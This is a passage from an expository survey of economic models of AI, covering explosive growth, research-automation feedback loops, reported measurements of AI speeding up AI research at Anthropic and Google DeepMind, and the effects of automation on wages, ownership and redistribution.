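How much worse depends again on how easily other inputs can substitute for the fixed one. If the fixed input is a gross complement to everything else, growth eventually stops, and the owners of that input receive nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income for them, and that share is not noticeably rising. Rare-earth metals are spread thinly throughout the Earth's crust, so people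 can extract more of them with enough energy.

In a milder case, the elasticity is 1 and land keeps a 5 percent share. Growth then settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress instead of accelerating. With progress of 1 percent a year, output would grow by 20 percent a year.

People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If the economy grew 20 percent a year with no gain in energy efficiency, energy use would equal all of that sunlight in about 47 years. If people were willing to capture only 1 percent of it, they would reach the limit in about 21 years. A shortage of energy could therefore end explosive growth within a few decades, even if it didn't prevent that growth from starting. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider land and energy possible bottlenecks, but complain that people who raise the objection rarely calculate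 how much growth the limits would allow.

Nordhaus replies that the energy and material needed for each unit of output can fall, potentially as fast as output grows. He cites computing as evidence. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, needed about 55 watts for each calculation per second. A modern desktop performs 10 trillion calculations per second on 75 watts, so the energy needed per calculation has fallen by a factor of roughly 10 trillion.

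This is a strong reply for computing, but it doesn't carry over well to the rest of the economy. Melting a ton of steel takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the design, and a person needs about as much food as in 1945. Nordhaus himself remarks that consumers may love their iPhones but "cannot eat the electronic output". Efficiency can therefore keep pace with explosive growth only if most of the additional output is things like software, which need very little matter or energy, and people want that much more of them.

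## Growth models in which machines do the research

Nordhaus and Hanson let machines take over work, but nobody in their models invents anything, and computers improve by a fixed percentage every year. Good had argued that machines would also do the inventing, and that an intelligence explosion would then be certain. Economists have since turned his argument into a condition on two numbers, which researchers can try to estimate.

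### The research equation

Growth economists often describe research with an equation like this one:

dA/dt = A^φ × S^λ

Here A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. S is research effort, which has mostly meant the number of human researchers.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects new research. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if later ones are harder because the easy ones have already been made.

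Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g(A) = S^λ / A^(1 − φ)

If φ is below 1, the denominator grows as technology improves, so researchers need ever more effort to achieve the next 1 percent. Growth stays steady only if the numerator keeps up, which requires

g(A) = λ/(1 − φ) × g(S)

If the ratio λ/(1 − φ) is 0.5 and research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 2 percent a year. If effort stops growing, the growth rate of technology declines toward zero.

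Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many AI researchers can run on the same computers, so S is proportional to A. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate becomes

g(A) = A^λ / A^(1 − φ) = A^(λ + φ − 1)

Growth now speeds up as technology improves if λ is larger than 1 − φ, that is, if λ/(1 − φ) is above 1. If the ratio is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce expands, and growth slows.

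The time technology takes to double changes by a factor of 2^(1 − φ − λ) from one doubling to the next. With λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes a year, the results are as follows:

| λ/(1 − φ) | Each doubling time compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 1,023 years |

At a ratio of 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only about 41 months. Technology would then be infinite, which is impossible, so the equation must stop applying before that. It can be used to find when growth starts to run away, but not where growth ends, because it leaves out limits on growth. Software, for example, can't become more efficient than the best possible program for the hardware.

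The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined Good's claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues recount in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on the capability already accumulated, with a single parameter for the returns. Growth fades toward zero if returns are decreasing, but capability becomes infinite in finite time if they are increasing. Aghion and his coauthors also modeled the automation of ordinary production. Ruan (2026) notes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that their results depend on bottlenecks and on how easily one input can replace another.

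It is unrealistic to assume a fixed stock of computers. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 and computing power grows by 40 percent a year. Before automation, if the number of human researchers had been growing equally fast, technology would have grown by 20 percent a year. Once AI does the research, research effort grows with both the computers and the software, so technology growth settles at 40 percent a year, because 0.5 × (40 + 40) = 40. Automating research would permanently double technology's growth rate without causing an explosion.

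### Estimating the ratio from past progress

Researchers can't observe λ and φ directly, but they can estimate the ratio by dividing the past growth of technology by the past growth of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional test for an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the test to AI software, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put the ratio above 1. In that case, the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development might produce much better ones within months, even with no additional computers.

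The result depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, so software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. They also report that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, so it has more than tripled each year. If researchers are the only input, the ratio is well above 1, because the number of researchers has grown much more slowly than software efficiency. But if progress comes mainly from experiments, and the computing power for experiments has grown as fast as the total stock, the ratio is only about 0.9.

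The need for experiments also weakens the feedback loop. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, but they still have to share the same chips to test their ideas. If researchers and experiments matter equally, the ratio has to exceed 2 instead of 1 for growth to run away, unless better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise warns that a shortage of computing power for experiments, or of training data, may slow software progress.

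Even a good estimate of the ratio is not enough to determine how fast an explosion would be, because different values of λ and φ can produce the same ratio. If λ is 0.5 and the ratio is still 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, instead of 0.71 times, and the runaway point comes after about 75 months instead of 41. So if researchers get in each other's way, an explosion could still happen but would take longer.

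Software is only one of the loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. AI could also design better chips or help build more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent, compared with about 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These figures are subjective judgments, so they are useful mainly for comparing the loops. The chip loops are probably more dependable but slower, since a new factory takes years to build.

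### The 13 percent threshold

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops with the rest of the economy. In its model, AI does a share of the tasks in each sector, including the sectors that research software, hardware and everything else. Better software and chips provide more AI workers for the same money, and people can reinvest those workers' output in still more of them. Growth is explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. "Explosive" here means that the growth rate keeps rising, not that it passes a particular percentage.

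In Davidson and colleagues' model, which case applies depends on the labor share, the strength of diminishing returns in each research sector, and the share of tasks that AI does. With returns estimated from past data, growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. At 8 percent, the long-run growth rate only doubles, so most of the effect comes in the last few percentage points before the threshold.

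Hardware research is the main reason 13 percent is enough. Davidson and colleagues take some of their estimates from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that the number of transistors on a chip had grown by about 35 percent a year since the early 1970s, and research effort by about 7 percent. The ratio of the two growth rates for chips is about 5.

If AI does a fifth of the tasks in chip research and people do the rest, chips that are 1 percent better raise research effort by 0.2 percent in the model. With a ratio of 5 between chip improvement and research effort, this extra effort improves chips by another 1 percent, so the loop can sustain itself without better software or a growing economy. The other loops reduce the share of tasks that AI must do. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about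 ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

In the simple version of the model, the 13 percent threshold applies to every sector at once rather than to AI's share of all work, so AI that does half of all programming and almost no construction doesn't meet it. An economy just above the threshold might also take many decades to show dramatic growth. The estimated returns to chip research come from half a century in which engineers could keep shrinking transistors, which may not continue.

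In one illustrative simulation, output becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Davidson and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Like the 13 percent figure, it leaves out bottlenecks because it is based on an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1, as in Hanson's model.

### Weak links in research

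Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti dispute that assumption in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). If tasks are gross complements, the tasks that people still do become weak links. Each additional AI worker then contributes less than the last, so the growth they cause tapers off. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and agree that it is important in the economics of AI. In another 2026 paper, which Ruan mentions, Jones contrasts a future of explosive growth with one in which bottlenecks limit growth.

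Imagine a laboratory with 100 equally important tasks and one person on each. At an elasticity of 0.5, its output is the harmonic mean of what it gets done on each task:

output = 100 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀₀)

At the start every x is 1, so output is 1. AI then makes 90 of the tasks available in unlimited amounts, so their terms fall to zero and only the other ten remain in the sum. If the people who did the 90 tasks leave, output is 100/10, or 10 times what it was. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those has ten people, the sum falls to 1, and output is 100 times what it was.

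A hundredfold gain is enormous, so AI could still matter a great deal despite weak links. But the laboratory gets this gain only once. Making the AI a million times faster at the 90 tasks adds nothing, because those tasks are already free. If research effort works this way, the ten tasks that need people stop the feedback loop in which better software leads to more research effort. At an elasticity of 1, the same 90 free tasks would make output infinite.

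It also matters whether people can move to the tasks that AI hasn't taken over. A programmer whose work has been automated can perhaps help to choose the next experiment. But if the remaining task is waiting three months for a training run to finish, ten people can't do it faster than one. The tenfold figure is the better estimate for that kind of bottleneck.

Davidson and colleagues reply that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. In the example with mobile workers, output is 1 divided by the square of the share of tasks that people do. To raise output by 30 percent a year, AI would have to reduce that share by about 12 percent a year, for instance from 10 percent to 8.8 percent. The growth rate would keep rising only if the share fell faster and faster. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how soon AI will learn the tasks it can't yet do, and speeding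 up the tasks it already does can't resolve that.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a model of AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The simple equation treats all progress as efficiency. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models, which the paper calls implausible. This is a good objection to assuming that enough copies of a mediocre system equal a brilliant one. It has less force if each new generation of AI is also more capable, but then the speed of an explosion depends on how quickly capability rises, which the ratio λ/(1 − φ) doesn't measure.

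### Measurements at Anthropic

Until recently, most evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research came from small trials and surveys. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes data suggesting that newer models probably speed up software developers, unlike the models of early 2025, but the trial method METR used had become unreliable. In a review of an Anthropic risk report that May, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's survey of its own staff, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

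METR later examined Anthropic's research and published its assessment on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

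The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he thinks the data on unreleased models rule out a single jump, at a model called Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. Anthropic's public models alone could be read that way.

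A faster pace could have causes other than AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check this guess very well because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

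In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if software alone accounts for a doubled pace, she reasons, software must be improving more than twice as fast. She allows for two to three times. She then assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in software research, which makes progress proportional to the square root of labor. The researchers' effective labor must therefore have grown four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up.

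Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own result. This is weak support, because METR doubts such self-reports. Her result also depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If software is improving 2.5 times as fast, equal weights imply about six times as much labor, before any adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find. With a weight of 0.7 on labor, the figure would be less than four.

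Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, so that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But a doubled pace doesn't show that the ratio λ/(1 − φ) is above 1. In the earlier example with a ratio of 0.5, automating research also doubled the pace, which then stayed constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases in which AI is enough to speed up progress even if human labor and training compute don't grow. Anthropic is still adding both. Stronger evidence would be a pace that kept rising for several years while computing power and staff grew no faster than before. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but the analysis behind that judgment is among the material Anthropic removed.

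Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, defined as roughly twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurements.

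### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research a month earlier, in October 2026, when it published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on its new model. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress and that its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

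Both companies used an index of model capabilities, so their results differ in more than wording. Anthropic may have automated more of its research. The indices may also respond differently to the same progress. A steady trend at Google would be much easier to reconcile with an outside estimate as low as 1.4 times than with an estimate of 2. The share of code that AI writes does not help decide between these explanations, because writing code may not be the task that limits the pace of research.

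On November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave recursive self-improvement much of the credit for the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This is a much weaker claim than saying that AI improves itself without them.

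His statement and the October report can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The report measured how fast capabilities were rising, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about what made them rise. In the research equation, effort has to keep growing to hold the pace steady, because ideas get harder to find. If AI supplied most of that additional effort, it would be a major factor in the lab's progress even though the trend hadn't changed. It is also possible that progress sped up after the period the report covered, or that his statement, an executive's description of his own products, was less careful than the report. Frequent model releases don't distinguish these possibilities, since a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

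## Models of wages, ownership and the human economic role

The average wage equals the labor share times output per worker, so workers can earn more while their share shrinks, as in the bakery example. Explosive growth alone therefore doesn't determine what happens to people who live by working. In economists' models, their wages may soar, stagnate or fall below the cost of food, and people's living standards often depend more on their assets than on their wages.

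### A small share of a very large output

In the production function used earlier to compare σ values, wages can rise more when labor's share of income falls than when it grows. Suppose again that labor stays fixed while effective machine capital grows 10,000-fold. At σ = 1.25, the labor share falls from 50 to 14 percent, but output rises 652-fold, so wages rise about 178-fold. At σ = 0.5, workers receive nearly all income, but output only doubles, so wages only quadruple.

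As long as machines are imperfect substitutes for people, more machines make human work a little more valuable. Trammell and Korinek credit Nordhaus with observing that when σ is above 1 but finite, wages rise rapidly with output even if workers become no more productive.

Perfect substitutes remove this benefit, but they don't by themselves lower wages. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the natives, wages return to their original level once investors have built enough workplaces for everybody. If the newcomers' skills differ, the natives' total wages rise, although natives in the jobs the newcomers do best may be worse off.

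Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, looked for the effect in past data. They estimate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019. They conclude that a further fall would raise average wages there and in all eleven other rich countries they studied. That conclusion is fragile because their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so the result depends on the unit of measurement and would change sign if they counted capital in thousands of dollars. They also acknowledge that a fall in the labor share caused by companies gaining market power would lower wages directly.

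### What makes wages fall

Robots can lower wages by drawing investment away from the equipment workers use. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots make some goods alone and people make others with equipment. When robots become more productive, investors shift money from equipment to robots until both earn the same return. People then have less equipment and produce less. If equipment receives a third of the income in the human sector, wages rise only if workers' own productivity grows more than half as fast as the robots' does. If robots improved by 10 percent a year, workers' productivity would have to grow by more than 5 percent a year for wages to rise. In rich countries, it has grown by about 2 percent a year.

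Wages can also fall if production depends on something scarce, such as land, though mainly when machines can do almost exactly what people do. As machines multiply on the same land, each additional worker, human or mechanical, adds less output. According to Trammell and Korinek, if only machines improve and land keeps a constant share of income, wages fall when σ is larger than 1 divided by that share. If land receives 5 percent of income, σ has to exceed 20, which is very close to perfect substitution. If land receives 20 percent, a σ above 5 is enough.

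### Does human work have an upper limit?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh study how wages change as the economy moves toward full automation. They divide work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. They rank these tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that keeps rising. The tasks are gross complements, so those that only people can do are bottlenecks in production.

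At first automation raises wages, because machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the rest. But as fewer tasks remain for humans, people crowd into them. Eventually each human task has as much labor as each automated task has capital, and some people go back to doing automated work for what a machine would cost. If one unit of capital can replace one worker, this happens when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L is the number of workers. With ten units of capital per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 percent.

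The fall in wages can be steep. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and a σ of 0.2, wages climb to almost seven times their starting level by the time machines do 83 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent before machines do 91 percent of tasks, which returns them to what people would earn with no automation.

Saving can postpone the fall, because more capital per worker raises the threshold. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. With their main parameters, if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year in the long run. At 9 percent a year, wages grow by 18 percent, the fastest possible. At 15 percent a year, investors can't build machines quickly enough and wage growth drops to 6 percent. Above 18 percent, wages collapse and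 stay down. The thresholds depend on how productive capital is, which Korinek and Suh set high enough for a fully automated economy to grow by 18 percent a year.

All of this assumes that some human tasks always remain. If there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can do, machines will eventually reach it, and wages will then collapse however much people save. In a simulation in which machines take 20 years to reach that limit, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are over. When machines take five years, wages collapse after about three. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) bases these timelines on the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave for the arrival of AGI. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks in a burst but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages also collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once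 people have accumulated enough capital to make labor scarce again.

Economists who doubt that human tasks will run out point to new jobs, such as web developer and data scientist, that had no counterparts a century ago. Korinek and Suh reply that such jobs recombine old mental operations. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging the result. Trammell and Korinek add that people have a finite set of abilities, and that a machine with all of them could also do any new job. This is a strong argument that a limit exists, since the brain is finite, but it doesn't show when machines would reach it.

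Korinek and Suh's main simulations hold technology and natural resources constant, but both can change the outcome. If machines also speed up research, output per worker rises even after labor is no longer scarce, so wages can recover from a collapse. If a mineral in fixed supply receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even at today's gradual pace of automation, because the shortage prevents people from accumulating capital fast enough to keep ahead of automation.

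### Wages capped by the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, or "compute", and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Nobody will then pay a worker more than it costs to replace them with compute. If the compute for an hour of bookkeeping costs $5, a bookkeeper can earn at most $5 an hour, however rich the economy becomes.

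Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing food and energy, science, and national security. In his model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. He calls other work "supplementary", such as hospitality, crafts, judging and perhaps academic economics. People may keep some of this work, but it doesn't pay better. They keep it because so many of them are available that their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

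Because wages are capped while output grows with compute, the labor share tends to zero. In Restrepo's model, the labor share cannot exceed the human fraction of all computing power. He puts a brain at 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second, so 8 billion people come to roughly 10^26 to 10^28. A 2023 estimate put the world's computers at about 10^21. They would need 16 to 23 doublings to match humanity, which would take about 10 to 13 years at one doubling every seven months. The limit therefore restricts the labor share very little at first and becomes severe only later. This calculation assumes that software needs about as much computing power as a brain to do the same work.

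Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages. The argument works if skill and compute are the only scarce resources. He concedes that a real zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for land, although he expects AGI to make land and energy more plentiful.

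The zone would also need tractors and factories, which his argument leaves out because the pre-AGI economy in his model produces with labor alone. Investors would supply them only if they earned as much there as from AI, which would leave less for wages. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages collapse but also end up no lower than they would be without machines, a weak guarantee for people who now work with a great many of them.

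The path to this outcome depends on whether computing or software is scarce. When software can already do a job but computing is expensive, machines take over gradually and workers have time to move. When computing is cheap but the software is missing, a single advance can automate a job overnight and suddenly cut the pay of people whose last valuable skill it replaces.

### Workers that owners can copy

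In Restrepo's model, each additional computer adds the same amount of output, so the cap on wages settles at a fixed level. Hanson assumes diminishing returns, as if land or another input were scarce, and computers that keep getting cheaper. Investors build machine workers as long as the machines' wages cover their cost, which pushes wages down toward that cost. If the price of computers halves every two years, a job that pays $40 an hour when machines take it over pays $1.25 ten years later. Hanson points out that wages could fall below what a human needs to survive if a machine costs less than that to keep running.

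The machines would be poor too, because their owners can copy them as fast as demand for labor grows. Their number therefore grows faster than output, and output per machine falls. Thomas Malthus made the same argument about human populations, which he expected to grow until most people had only enough to live on. Some of Hanson's machine workers could be uploaded people. A new copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Most of the minds in such an economy might live like the copied office workers in Vinge's "The Cookie Monster".

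People who own a constant fraction of all capital still get rich. In Hanson's main example, output doubles every 18 months while wages halve every two years, so within a few years they would hardly notice the loss of their wages.

### The same output under two kinds of ownership

A hypothetical country of 100 people produces $5 million a year. Wages make up 60 percent of this, or $30,000 per person, and the owners of capital receive the other $2 million. Machines then raise output tenfold, to $50 million, and wages fall to 5 percent of the total. Each person now earns $25,000 in wages, and the owners of capital receive $47.5 million.

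| Yearly income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each person, if all 100 own equal shares | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Each of 99 workers, if one person owns all the capital | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| The single owner | $2.03 million | $47.5 million |

If everyone owns an equal share, each person is ten times as rich and could stop working without much loss. If one person owns all the shares, the other 99 are poorer than before, even though the country produces ten times as much. Output, wages and technology are the same in both cases. Čapek's Domin promised that robots would end poverty but did not address ownership.

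Actual ownership is closer to the second case. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. The US coefficients are 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded stock. Labor income is less unequal partly because each person has only one brain, while nothing limits how much capital a person can own or inherit.

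### Saving and later generations

The division of income also affects how much capital the next generation has to work with. The economists Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff argued in 2012 that smart machines could make later generations poorer, and they returned to the idea in 2015 with Seth Benzell and others. In Edhan and Hellman's summary, displaced workers have less to save, so less new capital forms.

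In a simple example, young people save half their wages for retirement, and old people own the capital and spend what it earns. Better machines raise the income of the old but cut the wages of the young from $40,000 to $30,000. The young then save $15,000 instead of $20,000, so their children start work with a quarter less capital per person and may earn even less. The problem here is too little saving, which differs from the claim that displaced workers cause a slump by spending less.

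The result depends on who owns the capital. Trammell and Korinek note that this research concentrates on economies in which retirees eager to spend hold most of the capital. They also cite evidence that people who live mainly off capital currently save more of their income than people who live off wages. If that continues, a shift of income from workers to owners increases saving, and later generations inherit more machines, though ownership won't necessarily be more equal.

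In Edhan and Hellman's "automation breakaway", machine owners' savings can pay for further automation, so investors no longer need workers' savings. An investor who expects wages to fall may start relying less on those savings while they are still useful. Workers would then lose their importance in finance as well as in production.

Edhan and Hellman also find that average pay can be misleading. In their model, people keep doing a job as long as at least one of its core tasks requires a person. Total labor income can therefore fall as the number of these jobs shrinks, even if the pay for them rises.

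### Redistribution

As income moves from labor to capital, a government that wants to redistribute it has to tax capital. In the country with one owner, a 100 percent tax on wages would raise $2.5 million. A 10 percent tax on capital income would raise $4.75 million, enough to pay everyone $47,500. Each worker would then have $72,500, more than twice the original wage. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that taxes on labor income cannot function in the long run Restrepo describes.

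Growiec and colleagues survey proposals that include basic incomes, permits for robots, and taxes on computing, land, energy and consumption. They expect physical capital such as computers and robots to become the scarcest input once software can do all the thinking, so the owners of that capital would eventually receive almost all income. In their view, only policies that spread ownership of this capital, or the income from it, can reduce inequality for long. They favor "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a stake in the machines, or a basic income funded by capital taxes that grows with capital income. A fixed payment would soon become trivial relative to output. Paying everyone in the example $10,000 a year would take 20 percent of the original output but only 2 percent of the later output.

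These proposals work only where a government can collect the money. Growiec and colleagues point out that if foreigners own the machines, the effect on inequality at home is the same as if the machines owned themselves, as the companies in *Accelerando* do. A country with no AI industry may have little capital within its borders to tax.

A government also has to want to share the income. Autor and Kausik warn that countries rich in minerals often have low labor shares and rulers who keep much of the wealth. They cite Norway, which invests its oil profits in a public fund, as a counterexample. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so its experience is weak evidence about whether people could win such a fund after losing their economic importance. The fund would probably be easier to create while workers can still strike.

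### The case for a lasting human role

Some customers may prefer human workers. Trammell and Korinek observe that motor vehicles took over most of the work of horses, yet total spending on horses has not approached zero. If demand for human workers kept labor's weight in Hanson's model at 0.05, down from 0.25, wages would fall sharply and then grow with the economy. At his growth rate for this case, they would regain their old level in a little over five years.

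Restrepo replies that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. He doubts that many people would insist on a human. Korinek and Suh add that a robot priest might become indistinguishable from a human one, perhaps by making a few deliberate mistakes.

These replies are convincing when customers want a result, such as a cured child. They are weaker when customers are paying partly for a human to do the work, as in sport, because a faster machine doesn't make a footrace between people less interesting. No amount of computing could then replace the worker, so Restrepo's cap on wages wouldn't apply. However, the size of this market is unknown, and if a few owners had most of the income, many people's livelihoods would depend on those owners' tastes.

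Simon's example of the bookkeepers and stenographers relied on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Benzell and Fradkin discuss an extreme version in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, in which AGI is to people as people are to ants but might still leave small jobs to people because its time is worth more.

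Restrepo accepts the logic of comparative advantage but not the comfort that people take from it, because it implies only that human work has some positive price, which can be very low. When a small country trades with an enormous one, the enormous one often makes both goods and sets their prices. If an AI can do an hour of typing with ten cents' worth of computing, a typist can earn at most ten cents an hour. People also need food and space, and a machine economy might outbid them for both. They might not even get the ten cents, because dealing with a much slower partner has costs of its own.

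Governments could also reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic" if society keeps people in them after machines can do the work. With enough such jobs, labor stays scarce and wages can grow even when full automation is possible. But if AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, defendants would have good reason to demand them.

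Korinek and Suh simulate a broader law that slows automation everywhere to maximize wage growth, in the scenario where full automation would otherwise take 20 years. The government doesn't need to intervene until the 14th year, and from then on wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost 100 percent of what the economy could have produced. Without the law, a modest tax on that extra output could pay everyone more than those wages, so the law makes sense mainly if people value the work itself or don't trust the owners to keep paying.

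## Calibrated scenarios and what drives their numbers

Economists calibrate a model to get a growth figure from it, choosing its numbers from data where data exist and by judgment where they don't. A calibrated model can show what follows from its assumptions, but not how likely they are. Published results for AI range from about 1 percent more output after ten years to 23 percent growth in a single year. Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI does and how cheap and plentiful it becomes.

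### Acemoglu's low estimate

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, made the lowest of these estimates with Hulten's theorem. According to this theorem, a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by roughly the saving times that part's share of the economy. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, started from an estimate that AI could affect 20 percent of the work Americans do, measured by wages. He then assumed that using AI would pay off within ten years for 23 percent of that work. In two experiments, AI tools had cut labor costs by an average of 27 percent, which he converted into a 14.4 percent cut in total costs. The rest is multiplication:

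0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Total factor productivity therefore rises by 0.66 percent over the whole decade. With the investment this would attract, a country's total output, or gross domestic product (GDP), rises by about 1 percent. Acemoglu thinks even these estimates may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, he lowers his estimate of the productivity gain to 0.53 percent.

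The formula is sound for small changes, but its inputs are dated. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, and the cost savings from experiments published in 2023. If AI could profitably do all the exposed work and saved twice as much on it, the same formula would give 5.8 percent. Acemoglu's estimate also excludes any growth from faster research, because he thought AI was unlikely to produce large scientific advances within ten years.

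Other economists get higher figures without assuming anything like superintelligence. Conversable Economist's *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity* (2025) quotes economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They expect AI to add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, which would raise productivity by roughly 3 to 7 percent over a decade.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

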